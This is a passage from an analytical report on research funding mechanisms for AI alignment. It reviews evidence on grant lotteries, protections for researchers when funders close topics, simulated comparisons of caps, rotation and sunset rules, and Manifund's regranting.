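Lists of funders that use lotteries need checking. Goldberg and colleagues include the European Research Council, but *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) describes the council's procedure as a two-step expert review without a draw. A panel assesses a five-page synopsis, and the full proposal is reviewed only if the synopsis passes.

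Accounts of the Volkswagen Foundation's scheme also differ. Goldberg and colleagues list it as a draw among all proposals above a threshold, while Luebber and colleagues call it a tie-breaker. Research Professional News described a split in which a panel chose half the projects and a draw chose the other half. This would let the foundation compare the panel's choices with projects that won by chance. If the two groups did equally well, the panel's final selection would have added little.

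The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only for applications near the funding line. Its panels used random selection for 8 of 134 fellowship applications, according to *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*.

### Do lotteries save time?

New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which are worth about $100,000 each and make up 2% of its spending. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of applicants. Of the 126 who replied, 75% said the lottery made no difference to how long they spent on the application, and 16% said they spent less time.

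The New Zealand scheme is a weak test of Gross and Bergstrom's model, although this result seems to contradict it. Between 2013 and 2019, panels rejected 308 of 394 applications and the lottery rejected only 30. In 2016 and 2018, every application that passed the panel received a grant. Applicants therefore faced a strict review, and those who passed had a 65% chance of winning. In the model, odds like these would cut effort by about a third, which applicants might not notice when recalling how long they spent.

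Reviewers may not save much time either. *Sceptics and champions* (Davies and Ingram, 2025) describes a partial lottery that the University of Leeds tried for small internal grants to improve its research culture. Of the seven reviewers who answered a questionnaire, four said they had spent as long as usual and three couldn't compare. The round was easier for the university's staff, with 14 reviewers instead of 20 and no missing reviews. However, staff had also started assigning reviewers in pairs, which may explain why everyone finished.

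A draw before review can save much more work. Germany's Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education, which funds new approaches to teaching, asked applicants in 2024 for a summary of at most 1,500 characters. It received 6,033 summaries, drew 500 of the eligible ones at random, and invited only those 500 applicants to write a full proposal. Peer reviewers assessed the 461 proposals submitted, and the foundation funded 152 projects.

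Luebber and colleagues estimate that applications, review and administration cost €4.2 million, or 8% of the money awarded. They estimate that these would have cost €13.1 million without the draw. That figure comes from a simulation based on how many applicants said they would have written a full proposal anyway, which applicants may overstate.

Applicants and their collaborators reported spending about 11 hours on each short summary, including time to develop the idea. Thousands of people wrote summaries, so if those answers are typical, the summaries took about 65,000 hours in total, roughly twice as many as the full proposals.

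The main drawback of an early draw is that it rejects strong projects unread. Each eligible entry had a 9% chance of reaching review, however good it was. For an alignment funder that expects a few projects to matter far more than the rest, the loss from missing those projects could outweigh the time saved.

### Who applied and who won

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, introduced a lottery in 2022 for its Small Research Grants, which pay up to £10,000 for research expenses. The academy's fellows check each application against a quality threshold, and the academy then draws the winners at random from those that pass.

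The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose by about 70%, from around 600 a round to more than 1,100. About 60% of applicants passed the threshold. In one 2025 round, the Academy made 212 awards from 1,200 applications, a success rate of 18% (British Academy, 2025). If 60% of those applications passed the threshold, each one that passed had about a 29% chance in the draw.

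This growth may have cancelled any saving in applicants' time. With 600 applicants, the 212 awards would have drawn about three applications each, compared with almost six in 2025. Unless each applicant now spends half as long applying, researchers as a group spend more time per grant.

The academy also reports that its applicants and winners have become more ethnically diverse.

| Researchers' background | Applications before | Applications since | Awards before | Awards since |
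|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% | 19% | 11% | 17% |
| Black or Black British | 3% | 4% | 2% | 3% |

Both groups' share of awards grew because more of them applied. That share is still smaller than their share of applications, and the gap is as wide as before. By contrast, the share of winners who were independent scholars or worked outside Oxford, Cambridge and London rose from 85% to 87%, although the number of applications from outside those cities didn't change.

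Other figures from the trial suggest that the draw did more. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that after four rounds, non-white researchers had risen from 25% to 35% of applicants and from 19% to 34% of winners, so the gap between the two shares fell from six percentage points to one. The two reports use different categories and may cover different rounds, and neither gives a margin of error.

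Before the trial, Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke, the independent academics evaluating it, analysed earlier rounds and found that random allocation would not have changed the distribution of awards by gender, ethnicity, institution or geography, according to Campus Morning Mail's *brits trial lucky dip for research funding*. This supports the view that the lottery has worked mainly by changing who applies.

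The academy didn't assign applicants at random to a lottery or an ordinary competition, so its before-and-after figures could reflect other changes. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change…*, made a stronger comparison by also using applications to two of the academy's fellowship schemes. They attribute about 500 extra applicants a year to the lottery, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. The estimate depends on the assumption that interest in small grants and fellowships would otherwise have changed in the same way. Emond works for the academy.

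The Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), a UK public funder, has examined how far a draw can correct reviewers' biases. Since 2023 its main open scheme has funded the top-rated proposals outright and allowed a draw among those in the next band. NERC (2025) found smaller gaps in success rates by sex, ethnicity and disability than in the schemes this one replaced, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

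Some of the narrowing was also luck. The actual draw left gaps of about 2 percentage points by sex, 9 by ethnicity and 7 by disability, whereas a more typical draw would have left gaps of about 4, 12 and 8. Even a lottery among all the fundable proposals would have done little to narrow the gaps, because most of the difference arose when reviewers decided which proposals were fundable.

The German teaching scheme had more success with women, whose share of winners rose from 38% in 2022 to 47% under the lottery. But in 2022 the foundation had accepted only the first 600 proposals to arrive, which may have put off people who couldn't write one quickly. The increase might have been smaller if the lottery had been compared with an ordinary competition with a deadline.

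### Do applicants accept a draw?

In New Zealand, 63% of respondents found the lottery acceptable for Explorer Grants and 25% didn't. For other types of grant, 40% wanted a lottery and 37% were against it. Several said they would accept a wider lottery if outstanding proposals were funded first.

Winning affects applicants' opinions of the lottery. Among those who knew their result, 78% of winners approved of it, compared with 44% of those the panel had rejected. Winners were also more than twice as likely to answer the survey. If each group had replied at the same rate, support among these applicants would have been about 50% instead of 55%. The 2019 round is probably the fairest test, because Liu and colleagues asked applicants before the results came out. Of the 50 who replied, 37 approved.

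Just under half of applicants to the German scheme preferred the lottery to an ordinary competition with the same overall success rate, and almost as many preferred the competition. Most liked the lottery because it saved them work, but only 35% considered it the fairer system and 25% expected it to fund better projects.

The Leeds applicants were more sceptical. Four of the 12 who replied were not at all convinced by the university's reasons, including two who had won. Three said chance had made them less keen to apply. The lottery hardly affected the outcome, because the university drew lots among only six proposals and could afford one of them. Some applicants couldn't tell from their rejection letter whether they had failed the review or lost the draw.

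A rejection letter that says the applicant passed the quality test could help a researcher a good deal. Hetan Shah, the British Academy's chief executive, told Times Higher Education that junior academics were more comfortable reporting a rejection when they could say they had passed, though he described this evidence as anecdotal. Such a letter would matter in alignment, where an applicant turned down by one funder often has to approach another that knows the first.

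Nearly all these opinions concern small or unusual grants. A lottery for £10,000 in expenses is easier to accept than one that decides whether a nonprofit can pay its staff. Alignment funders make both kinds of grant, and the surveys are a reasonable guide only to opinions about small grants like the first.

### Quality and topic mix

None of these trials has yet compared the research of lottery winners with what a ranking would have funded. The British Academy extended its trial to 2028 partly because the grants last up to two years, so the first three years produced too few results to judge. In Germany, reviewers rated the proposals at 46 on a scale from 0 (worse than expected) to 100 (better than expected), which is close to what they expected. Luebber and colleagues weren't allowed to read the proposals, so they couldn't check the quality themselves.

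The trial reports also don't break down awards by research topic. Shah said that the academy's lottery had funded a wider range of projects, with more ideas that "go against the stream", but he gave no figures. Thomas and colleagues suggest that a larger pool of applicants could bring more varied ideas, but they didn't measure whether it did. A more varied group of applicants may still choose the same topics as everyone else.

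If topics follow the same pattern as ethnicity at the British Academy, a lottery would change the mix of funded topics mainly by changing who applies. In alignment, this could help or hurt neglected topics. Theorists who assume a panel would reject them might apply for the first time. But a lottery could attract many more researchers with competent, routine interpretability projects, and a plain draw would fund them in proportion to their numbers.

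## Protecting researchers and long projects when funding moves

When a funder caps a topic, drops it from a priority list or lets its funding expire, the people working on it have to find other money or other work. A professor with a permanent post keeps a salary but may have to let assistants go. An independent researcher who lives on a grant loses their whole income. A funder can soften the change in several ways, but each one costs money or slows the move to new topics.

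### How long alignment grants last

Single-project grants under Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) would typically last six months to two years. Schmidt Sciences offers one to three years in both tiers of its 2026 call, so a larger grant pays for a bigger team rather than a longer project. The same is true of the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, where grants of up to $300,000 and up to $1 million both run for one or two years.

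Some organisations get longer support. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites Open Philanthropy's 2021 award of $11 million over five years to CHAI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The 2025 call also offered start-up money for new university labs and general support for research nonprofits, neither of which is tied to a single project.

Short project grants are an awkward fit for some of the research Open Philanthropy wanted. It asked for fundamental work towards safety methods that would still hold for AI systems far more capable than people, and acknowledged that such work often takes years or decades to produce usable techniques. A two-year grant can pay for the start, but the researchers have to win several more to continue.

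### Who bears the cost

Independent researchers have the least protection. *I'm leaving AI alignment* is an account by a researcher who had nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020, then applied unsuccessfully to two funds. The researcher knew of no other promising source of money and no alignment organisation that would hire someone remotely. The budget was $5,000 a month, which also had to cover social insurance and savings for periods without a grant. With nine months of funding and a wait of almost seven months, as in the Alignment Project's first round, a researcher would have to apply for the next grant within about two months of starting.

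Doctoral students need money for longer than most grants last. A five-year doctorate paid for with two-year grants needs at least two renewals. If each renewal has an 80% chance of success, the chance that funding lasts the full five years is only 64%. With three-year grants, the student needs only one renewal, so the chance is 80%. Many universities will support a student through teaching when a grant ends, so the student may keep their place but lose research time.

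A small organisation with one main funder has to make staffing decisions before it knows whether the funder will renew its grant. If it waits, it may run out of money with salaries still to pay, but if it warns staff early that they may lose their jobs, its best people may leave even if the funder later renews.

No published survey seems to show how many alignment researchers have only a few months of funding left. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) drew on answers from about 125 alignment researchers, so a survey on this question would be feasible. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes a fair amount of burnout that its author saw during a summer at a shared office for AI safety organisations, and similar concerns heard from others. But burnout has many causes, and one person's impression can't show how much of it comes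 from insecure funding.

### What happens when a renewal is late

Biomedicine offers much better evidence. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied standard NIH grants that expired between 2005 and 2018 and were then renewed. About a fifth of the renewals arrived more than 30 days late, often because Congress had not passed a budget or the application needed a second attempt. Half of these delays lasted more than 88 days.

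The researchers used payroll records from 33 universities to find everyone who worked in the affected labs, and tax records to see what happened to them. They compared people whose lab had a funding gap with people whose lab's grant expired in the same year but continued without a gap. About 4,200 people worked in labs with a single standard grant, and 13,500 in labs with several.

In the single-grant labs, a funding gap made people 3 percentage points more likely to have no US earnings over the next five years. In labs without a gap, the share with no US earnings rose by about 8 points over the same period, so a gap made that increase more than a third larger. The effect depended heavily on the person's job.

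| Position in a single-grant lab | Increase in the chance of having no US earnings |
|---|---|
| Faculty | 0.3 points (indistinguishable from zero) |
| Postdocs and graduate students | 6.1 points |
| Technicians, other staff and undergraduates | 2.6 points |

About half of the people who dropped out of US employment had left the country by the 2020 census, and among postdocs and graduate students the figure was around 70%. Most of those who dropped out were publishing less. Others left their universities sooner than they otherwise would have. People who stayed in US jobs throughout earned about 20% less than their counterparts in labs without a funding gap, so they don't seem to have moved to better-paid work in industry.

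In labs with several standard grants, a gap had no detectable effect on employment. Lab heads explained in interviews that they could move salaries to another grant while they waited. The lack of an effect in these labs also makes the main result more convincing, because a hidden difference between late and punctual renewals would probably have shown up there too.

Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. Tham and colleagues point out that a lab doesn't know during the gap whether the money will come. A technician may therefore take another job in the first month. One lab head lost a technician this way just before the funding arrived.

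The study probably understates what happens when a topic closes, because every grant in it was eventually renewed. But alignment researchers who can train and test large models may find well-paid work more easily than a biology postdoc. In their case, the more likely harm is that the field loses them to jobs outside alignment.

### Howard Hughes investigators

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives selected scientists much more security than NIH does. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) examined whether the institute's terms lead to more original research. The institute appointed most investigators for five years at a time and let them change direction freely. If it ended an appointment, it funded the scientist for two more years while they looked for other support.

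The first review was lenient. About 15% of investigators lost their appointments, and the decision was unrelated to how much they had published. At the second review, 28% of the remaining investigators lost their appointments, and those with more highly cited papers were less likely to lose theirs.

The institute picks people who are already very successful, so a simple comparison with other scientists would have been misleading. Azoulay and colleagues therefore started with 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 and 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. The prizes were small, so the winners still relied on ordinary grants, mainly from NIH.

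The researchers then estimated each scientist's chance of becoming a Hughes investigator from the highly cited papers they had published as head of a lab, NIH funding, career stage, gender, degree and type of lab. They removed four investigators who were too successful to have a good match and 45 prize winners who had very little chance of appointment. That left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. In the main comparison, they gave the most weight to the prize winners most similar to the investigators and measured how each group's output changed after the appointment date.

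Appointment increased the number of papers investigators published by 39%, the number among the most cited 5% in their year by 55%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 97%. Their papers also used newer subject keywords and overlapped less with the investigators' earlier work.

Azoulay and colleagues also found 35% more flops among the investigators, counting a paper as a flop if its citation rank was below that of anything the scientist had published before appointment. Some of this increase comes from publishing more. In one of the weighted comparisons, total papers rose by about 26% and flops by about 31%, so the share of papers that flopped hardly changed. The evidence that investigators explored new subjects is stronger than the evidence that each paper was riskier.

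For about three years after appointment, the investigators did no better than the prize winners, and their output pulled ahead only after four or five. If the institute had judged the programme after three years, it would have seen almost no benefit.

The study can't show how much of the difference came from security. Hughes investigators also had generous budgets, detailed advice from eminent reviewers and freedom to choose their projects. Per dollar, they did not publish more papers than NIH-funded scientists. The selection committee may have chosen people who were about to try something new anyway. And the investigators already had university posts, whereas an alignment researcher at a nonprofit may depend on the grant for their job. The results are therefore better evidence for giving proven researchers time and freedom than for lengthening every alignment grant.

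### Honouring grants and giving notice

The least a funder can do is pay out the grants it has already made. Suppose it spends $10 million a year on two-year grants that start at even intervals, then closes every topic at once. The grants have a year left on average, so the funder still owes $10 million. That is no more than it had promised, but the money can't go to new topics. With five-year grants, it would owe $25 million.

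Honouring existing grants does little for someone whose grant ends next month, so the funder could guarantee every grantee at least 12 months of funding from the day it announces the closure. In the example, half the grantees have less than 12 months left and would need six more on average, which would cost $2.5 million. A more generous funder could give every grantee a tie-off grant that covers the 12 months after their existing grant ends.

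| Promise to grantees | Spending in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Cost beyond existing grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing grants run to their end | $7.5 million | $2.5 million | nothing | nothing |
| At least 12 months from the announcement | $10 million | $2.5 million | nothing | $2.5 million |
| 12 more months after each grant ends | $10 million | $7.5 million | $2.5 million | $10 million |

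To keep the last promise even if every topic closes at once, the funder needs a reserve of up to $10 million. If a third of the topics close each year, tie-off grants cost about $3.3 million a year on top of the $10 million annual budget. If the grants have to come out of that budget, they take $2.5 million and leave $7.5 million for active topics.

A funder that rotates topics on schedule can pay these costs as they arise. It needs the full reserve if its own income could fall suddenly, because then it may have to close many topics in a year when it has no money to spare. Setting aside $3.3 million a year would build the reserve in about three years.

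Funding a notice period costs much less for individuals than for organisations. Another 12 months costs $60,000 for a researcher who lives on $5,000 a month, and $2 million for a nonprofit with an annual budget of $2 million. A funder with a small reserve could promise individuals a year's notice and organisations six months.

Warning researchers that their funding might end can also do harm. One lab head told Tham and colleagues that a union contract required six months' warning to staff if funding wasn't secure. Some staff who get this warning will leave even if the money arrives on time. A funder should therefore give notice once it has decided to close a topic, and avoid telling everyone every year that their topic might close.

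### Bridge money and overlapping grants

Bridge money pays a group's salaries between grants. Tham and colleagues report that in a sample of single-grant NIH labs, the median lab spent $13,900 a month on wages and $900 on payments to suppliers. Covering three months of wages for such a lab would cost about $42,000.

If the funder then renews the grant, it can deduct the bridge funding from the new award, so it loses money only on groups it turns down. If 20 groups wait three months for a decision and half are renewed, the net cost is $420,000, and the unsuccessful groups have at least had three months to look for something else.

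Universities offered NIH labs some bridge money, but it apparently did little to prevent people from leaving. Lab heads said the sums were too small to keep their staff, and a grants administrator said universities were more willing to pay for one-off purchases such as equipment. A funder that wants to keep a team together should promise bridge money for salaries before the old grant ends, since even short gaps did damage. Better still, it could decide on renewals early enough that nobody needs bridge money.

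A funder can also give a group two smaller grants that end a year apart instead of one large grant. The NIH labs with several standard grants were protected from gaps even though the same agency paid for all of them. But two grants mean more paperwork, and the second doesn't protect the group if both cover the same topic and the funder stops funding that topic. To be protected in that case, the group needs a grant on another topic or from another funder.

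### Reducing payments gradually

A funder that tapers a programme steadily from $10 million a year to nothing over two years spends $10 million after the decision, the same as if it paid the full amount for one year and then stopped.

Whether it is better to shrink a grant gradually or give a year of full pay depends on the size of the group. A nonprofit with 20 staff can finish some projects, move people to others and look for new donors while its grant shrinks. A lone researcher can't live on half of $5,000 a month, so a year of full pay is more useful. Two-person teams have a similar problem, because the first cut may remove one person and stop the project.

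A taper also works badly if the group uses the early payments to hire. The funder could require that new staff and students on a shrinking grant have another source of money for later years. This would protect people who haven't yet started working on the topic, but would make it harder for the group to replace anyone who leaves.

### Funding people in place of topics

A funder that supports a person for five years, whatever they work on, can close a topic without ending anyone's salary. Researchers can also leave a topic they think is exhausted without first winning a new grant. The Hughes investigators changed direction more than similar scientists, but freedom may not be the only reason. The institute also urged them to take risks, and its first reviewers looked for new projects with uncertain outcomes.

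The geneticist Mario Capecchi took the same freedom without permission. In 1980 he asked NIH to fund three projects. Its reviewers disliked the third, which was to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, and NIH advised him to drop it. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work that followed. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if he hadn't got good enough results in time. Azoulay and colleagues retell his story, but it is a poor guide to how often such gambles succeed, because people rarely retell the failures.

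The main drawback of personal awards is that the funder has less control over topics. Suppose a funder with $10 million a year gives ten people $200,000 a year each. If six of them choose interpretability, the funder spends $1.2 million on that topic regardless of its cap. It could subtract this amount from the cap, but that would leave less money for interpretability researchers who rely on ordinary grants.

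Personal awards also depend on choosing the right people. The Hughes institute chose scientists who had already run their own labs, and its results may not apply to someone with two papers and no team. An alignment funder could begin by extending the offer for researchers who report negative results, so that anyone whose topic closes may spend the rest of a project grant on another topic. This would require only extra staff time to check the new plan.

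### A reserved share for long work

A doctorate, a theory with no early tests, and a study that follows the same AI deployments for several years are all hard to divide into two-year pieces. A funder can reserve part of its budget for projects like these and exempt them from rotation.

If a funder reserves 20% of a $10 million annual budget for five-year grants of $200,000 a year, it can support ten groups at a time, with two starting each year. At any time, it has promised about $5 million for future years. If its budget then falls by half, the reserved share rises from 20% to 40%, and the whole cut falls on shorter projects.

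Applicants will have a reason to describe ordinary projects as long ones, so the funder can ask what they would have after two years and why it would be of little use to anyone else. A team that could publish a working tool in 18 months and then extend it doesn't need a five-year promise.

The Hughes results suggest that a review in the third year should check only that the group is doing serious work, since the benefits appeared later. But a new kind of AI system can make an alignment question irrelevant within five years, so the funder could let groups change their methods, or even their question, without losing the grant.

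### Do protections bring back the inertia?

Funders usually adopt caps, rotation or sunset clauses to move money that would otherwise stay where it is, and a critic could fairly object that protections keep it there. In the example with two-year grants, giving everyone a tie-off grant doubles what the funder spends after deciding to leave, from $10 million to $20 million. If a third of its topics close each year, a quarter of a fixed budget always goes to topics it has already decided against.

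The objection is weaker against a guarantee of 12 months from the announcement, which adds only $2.5 million and delays nothing beyond the second year. Both promises also have an end date. A sunset clause is meant to remove the inertia of renewals that can continue forever, so a tie-off grant is a problem mainly if grantees can turn it into another renewal. They will have a year to press for one, but the funder can reduce that pressure by refusing to reconsider the closure during the year unless someone produces a new result.

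Protections may make it easier to close a topic, since reviewers and staff will be less reluctant if nobody loses their income the next month. Nobody seems to have tested whether funders with generous exit terms close more topics, but counting only the cost of those terms would leave out this possible benefit.

A theoretical model by Manso, which Azoulay and colleagues use, also supports some deliberate inertia in funding. In the model, people try untested ideas more readily if the funder commits in advance not to drop them after poor early results. The funder has to keep that commitment even when ending the project looks sensible, or researchers won't believe it. This supports protection at the start of a project and much less later, as with the Hughes institute's lenient first review and stricter second one. It doesn't support protecting a direction that has already had several chances.

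A funder can avoid much of the conflict by protecting researchers without protecting their topic. Personal awards do this directly. Notice, bridge money and tie-off grants can do it too if recipients may use them to retrain or start on another topic, since changing topic takes time and reduces their output. If recipients must use this support for the original project, it keeps the old topic going. Honouring a grant exactly as written protects both the researcher and the topic, as does reserving a share of funding for a particular question.

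Doctoral students are the main exception. A fourth-year student may have to finish a thesis on the old topic, because starting a new one would take years. The funder can pay for that student to finish without paying the lab to recruit another.

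## Combining the rules in one programme and testing them

To compare the rules on equal terms, take an invented funder that spends $30 million a year for six years on six topics, A to F. Half of the good proposals it receives are on topic A. All its numbers are made up, and they rest on these assumptions:

- Every grant costs $1 million, which the funder counts in the year of the award, so it makes 30 grants a year.
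- Each year brings 100 new proposals good enough to fund, 50 on A and 10 on each other topic. UK AISI shortlisted about as many for the Alignment Project's first round.
- Applicants don't relabel their work, reapply or give up, and other funders don't react.
- Reviewers who rank proposals prefer topic A. A good proposal on A has twice the chance of a good proposal on any other open topic.

The funder could run the programme in six ways:

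- With no rule, it pays for the 30 highest-ranked proposals.
- A 30% cap allows at most nine grants a year on A.
- A two-year rotation opens A, B and C, then D, E and F, then A, B and C again.
- A three-year sunset ends funding for A after year 3, and nobody renews it.
- A partial lottery draws 30 winners from the 100 good proposals.
- The combination caps A at nine grants for three years. The cap then drops to three unless a review votes to keep it at nine, and here nobody does. The funder draws lots among the proposals on A, and separately among the rest.

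The table shows the number of grants, or millions of dollars, that go to A and to the other five topics combined. The lottery figures are averages.

| Rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 20 / 10 | 20 / 10 | 20 / 10 | 20 / 10 | 20 / 10 | 20 / 10 | 120 / 60 |
| 30% cap | 9 / 21 | 9 / 21 | 9 / 21 | 9 / 21 | 9 / 21 | 9 / 21 | 54 / 126 |
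| Two-year rotation | 25 / 5 | 25 / 5 | 0 / 30 | 0 / 30 | 25 / 5 | 25 / 5 | 100 / 80 |
| Three-year sunset | 20 / 10 | 20 / 10 | 20 / 10 | 0 / 30 | 0 / 30 | 0 / 30 | 60 / 120 |
| Partial lottery | 15 / 15 | 15 / 15 | 15 / 15 | 15 / 15 | 15 / 15 | 15 / 15 | 90 / 90 |
| Combination | 9 / 21 | 9 / 21 | 9 / 21 | 3 / 27 | 3 / 27 | 3 / 27 | 36 / 144 |

Rotation does little to limit A, because when A is open it competes with two other topics instead of five and takes 25 grants. The order of rotation also matters, because A would receive only 50 grants in total if D, E and F went first. The lottery removes the effect of the reviewers' preference for A but not of A's advantage in numbers. In about seven out of ten draws, A would get between 13 and 17 grants.

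### Is the crowded topic spent or still productive?

Whether the combined rules help depends on what happens to topic A. Suppose a grant on any topic is worth one point in the first three years. From year 4, a grant on A is worth half a point if the topic is exhausted and one and a half points if it has become more productive. Grants on the other topics are still worth one point.

The last two columns of the next table account for overlap between projects by valuing each grant on A after the tenth in a year at half as much as each of the first ten. The other topics never receive more than ten grants in a year.

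| Rule | A spent | A productive | A spent, with overlap | A productive, with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 150.0 | 210.0 | 127.5 | 172.5 |
| 30% cap | 166.5 | 193.5 | 166.5 | 193.5 |
| Two-year rotation | 155.0 | 205.0 | 132.5 | 167.5 |
| Three-year sunset | 180.0 | 180.0 | 165.0 | 165.0 |
| Partial lottery | 157.5 | 202.5 | 146.3 | 183.8 |
| Combination | 175.5 | 184.5 | 175.5 | 184.5 |

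Without overlap, the ranking of the rules reverses completely between the two futures. The sunset is best if A is spent and worst if A is productive, and the opposite is true of having no rule. The rules' scores differ only because of the number of grants on A in years 4 to 6, so a funder that considers the two futures equally likely would expect 180 points from every rule.

With overlap, the cap beats having no rule in both of A's possible futures, so the case for it doesn't depend on predicting which one will occur. If the two futures are equally likely, the cap and the combination each average 180 points, the sunset and the lottery 165, and rotation and no rule 150. A funder that wants to justify a cap should therefore check its own portfolio for projects that repeat one another. To justify ending a topic, it needs evidence that the topic is running out of useful work.

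The scores overstate how well the lottery performs because they assume that reviewers can't tell which good proposals on a topic are best. If ranked projects were worth just 5% more than randomly drawn ones, having no rule would tie with the lottery in the first column. Wang's study of rejected conference papers found a modest advantage for ranking.

They also put the sunset and the combination at a disadvantage, because they assume nobody uses the chance to review A. If reviewers correctly kept the combination's cap at nine because A was productive, the combination's score would rise from 184.5 to 193.5. If they kept it there by mistake when A was spent, the score would fall from 175.5 to 166.5. Renewing A under the sunset changes the score more, because A goes back to 20 grants a year. Without overlap, renewal adds 30 points if it is correct and subtracts 30 if it is mistaken. The choice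 of default then follows the same reasoning as for a single direction.

### How the rules interact

Two rules that are mild on their own can be severe if they start together. Suppose the funder has no rule for three years, then introduces the lower cap from the combined rules in year 4. New grants on A fall from 20 to three, and a good proposal's chance of funding drops from 40% to 6%. If the funder had first capped A at nine grants in year 3, the loss would have come in two steps, of 11 grants and then six. A reserve for tie-off grants would also have supported fewer groups at once.

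Adding a lottery to rotation leaves applicants unsure both when their topic will be open and whether they will be drawn. When A, B and C are open, 70 good proposals compete for 30 grants, so each has a 43% chance. About a third of teams on topic B that enter in both years would lose both times and then have to wait two years. If the funder names its topics only one round ahead, those teams wouldn't know whether B was coming back. Losing a draw also wouldn't help them improve their proposals. The combined programme therefore leaves out rotation. A funder that wants both rotation and a lottery would need to offer automatic re-entry or run an open competition alongside.

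Combining a cap with rotation can leave money unspent. When only topics A, B and C are open, the cap limits A to nine grants, and B and C have just 20 good proposals between them. The funder would make 29 grants and have $1 million left over. Excluding closed topics from a percentage cap wouldn't help, because B and C have too few good proposals.

Set-asides can make a cap pointless or impossible to keep. If the funder reserves 15% of its budget for each of the five smaller topics, only 25% remains for A, so the 30% cap never applies. But if the funder reserves $12 million for researchers new to the field and they spend 80% of it on A, that $9.6 million already exceeds the $9 million cap. The funder has to decide beforehand which rule takes priority, or staff will decide case by case, which the rules were meant to avoid.

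### Regranting as an alternative

A funder can also spread its money by giving several people separate budgets and letting each choose grants. Manifund calls these people regrantors. Many work at AI companies or run safety organisations. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million. In the 2025 cycle, which ran until mid-2026, they made 146 grants worth $2.0 million to nearly 90 projects.

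The titles of those 146 grants give a rough idea of their topics. Seven grants, worth about $35,000, clearly fund interpretability work, including support for the software libraries SAELens and TransformerLens. That is less than 2% of the money, or about 3% with the doubtful cases included. Films, videos, journalism, blogging and similar projects received about $355,000, or 18%.

The interpretability figure is striking because one of the biggest regrantors, Neel Nanda, leads work on the subject at Google DeepMind. He gave away about $450,000, of which only about 5% clearly went to interpretability. His largest grant was $200,000 to Forethought, which studies how to manage the transition to superintelligent AI. He said he gave $60,000 for a blogging fellowship because existing funders had missed it. Regrantors who look for such gaps may avoid crowded topics even without a cap.

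But regrantors with separate budgets may still choose the same projects. Five regrantors gave Forethought a total of $365,000 in February 2026, which was 18% of the cycle's funding. The three largest projects received about a third of the money, and seven of the eight largest had more than one regrantor. We can't tell from a list of amounts and months whether these regrantors reached the same view independently or some followed others.

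Manifund's list also leaves out the projects that regrantors turned down. Interpretability teams may have applied and been turned down, or may not have applied because they had better-funded options. And a regrantor who invites a group to apply, as Nanda did with Forethought, isn't choosing from a pool of proposals. The data can show how varied the funded projects are, but not whether regranting made them more varied.

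Nor can they show whether the choices were good. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, a fundraising post, highlights $143,000 that regrantors gave in 2023 to Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the field's main funder. Manifund estimates that if its early grants had been an investment, they would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than its entire regranting budget so far. But Manifund chose this example after Timaeus had succeeded. The estimate also treats a large grant from Coefficient Giving as proof of value. This rewards regrantors for anticipating that funder's taste, so donors who use regrantors to get away from that taste need another measure.

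The post's better argument is that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because each person knows of a few opportunities that others don't. This works only if they know of different opportunities, and Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* acknowledges that the pool needs people with more varied networks. It names 34 candidates but lists only one in that category, a student working at Constellation, an AI safety organisation that also employs another candidate.

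The 2026 round on grantmaking.ai, a public database of funding opportunities, has a similar weakness. According to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, three reviewers would distribute $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. All three are Manifund regrantors (*Find funding fast*), so the round is hardly a second, independent test of plural judgement. However, the organisers reserved $100,000 for the best commenters to give away, which could bring in people the reviewers don't know.

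A commenter on the announcement worried that reviewers would be swayed by the first comments or by famous names, and suggested collecting their views privately before any discussion. The organisers had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for this round. Recording private scores would take almost no effort and would show how often reviewers agreed before they talked, which is missing from the Forethought case.

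In the invented programme, the funder could give 30 regrantors $1 million each. If each has a two-thirds chance of choosing A, they will spend $20 million on it on average, the same as with no rule. Adding regrantors makes that total less variable but doesn't lower the average. Regranting helps if some of them change their minds. Suppose half of those who favour A notice in year 4 that it is exhausted and move elsewhere. Without overlap, regranting then scores 165 points, about the same as the cap, and it scores 210 if A is productive and nobody leaves. With overlap, it scores 150 if A is exhausted, well behind the cap's 166.5, because too many regrantors chose A in the early years.

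Regranting on that scale would also be new. Manifund hopes to raise $2–5 million for 2026, with starting budgets of $50,000 to $200,000. A regrantor who chooses well with $100,000 may not know of enough good projects to spend $1 million on. A funder could try regranting with a tenth of its budget and use the combination for the rest.

### Recording the starting point

A funder can learn whether a rule works only if it decides beforehand what would count as working. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), an alliance of funders, universities and technologists, helps funders test their rules this way. Stafford (2026), in *Funder Experiments, Experimental Funders*, sets out the institute's three requirements: the design must allow conclusions about cause and effect, and the funder must choose its main outcome and analysis in advance and publish the results whatever they are.

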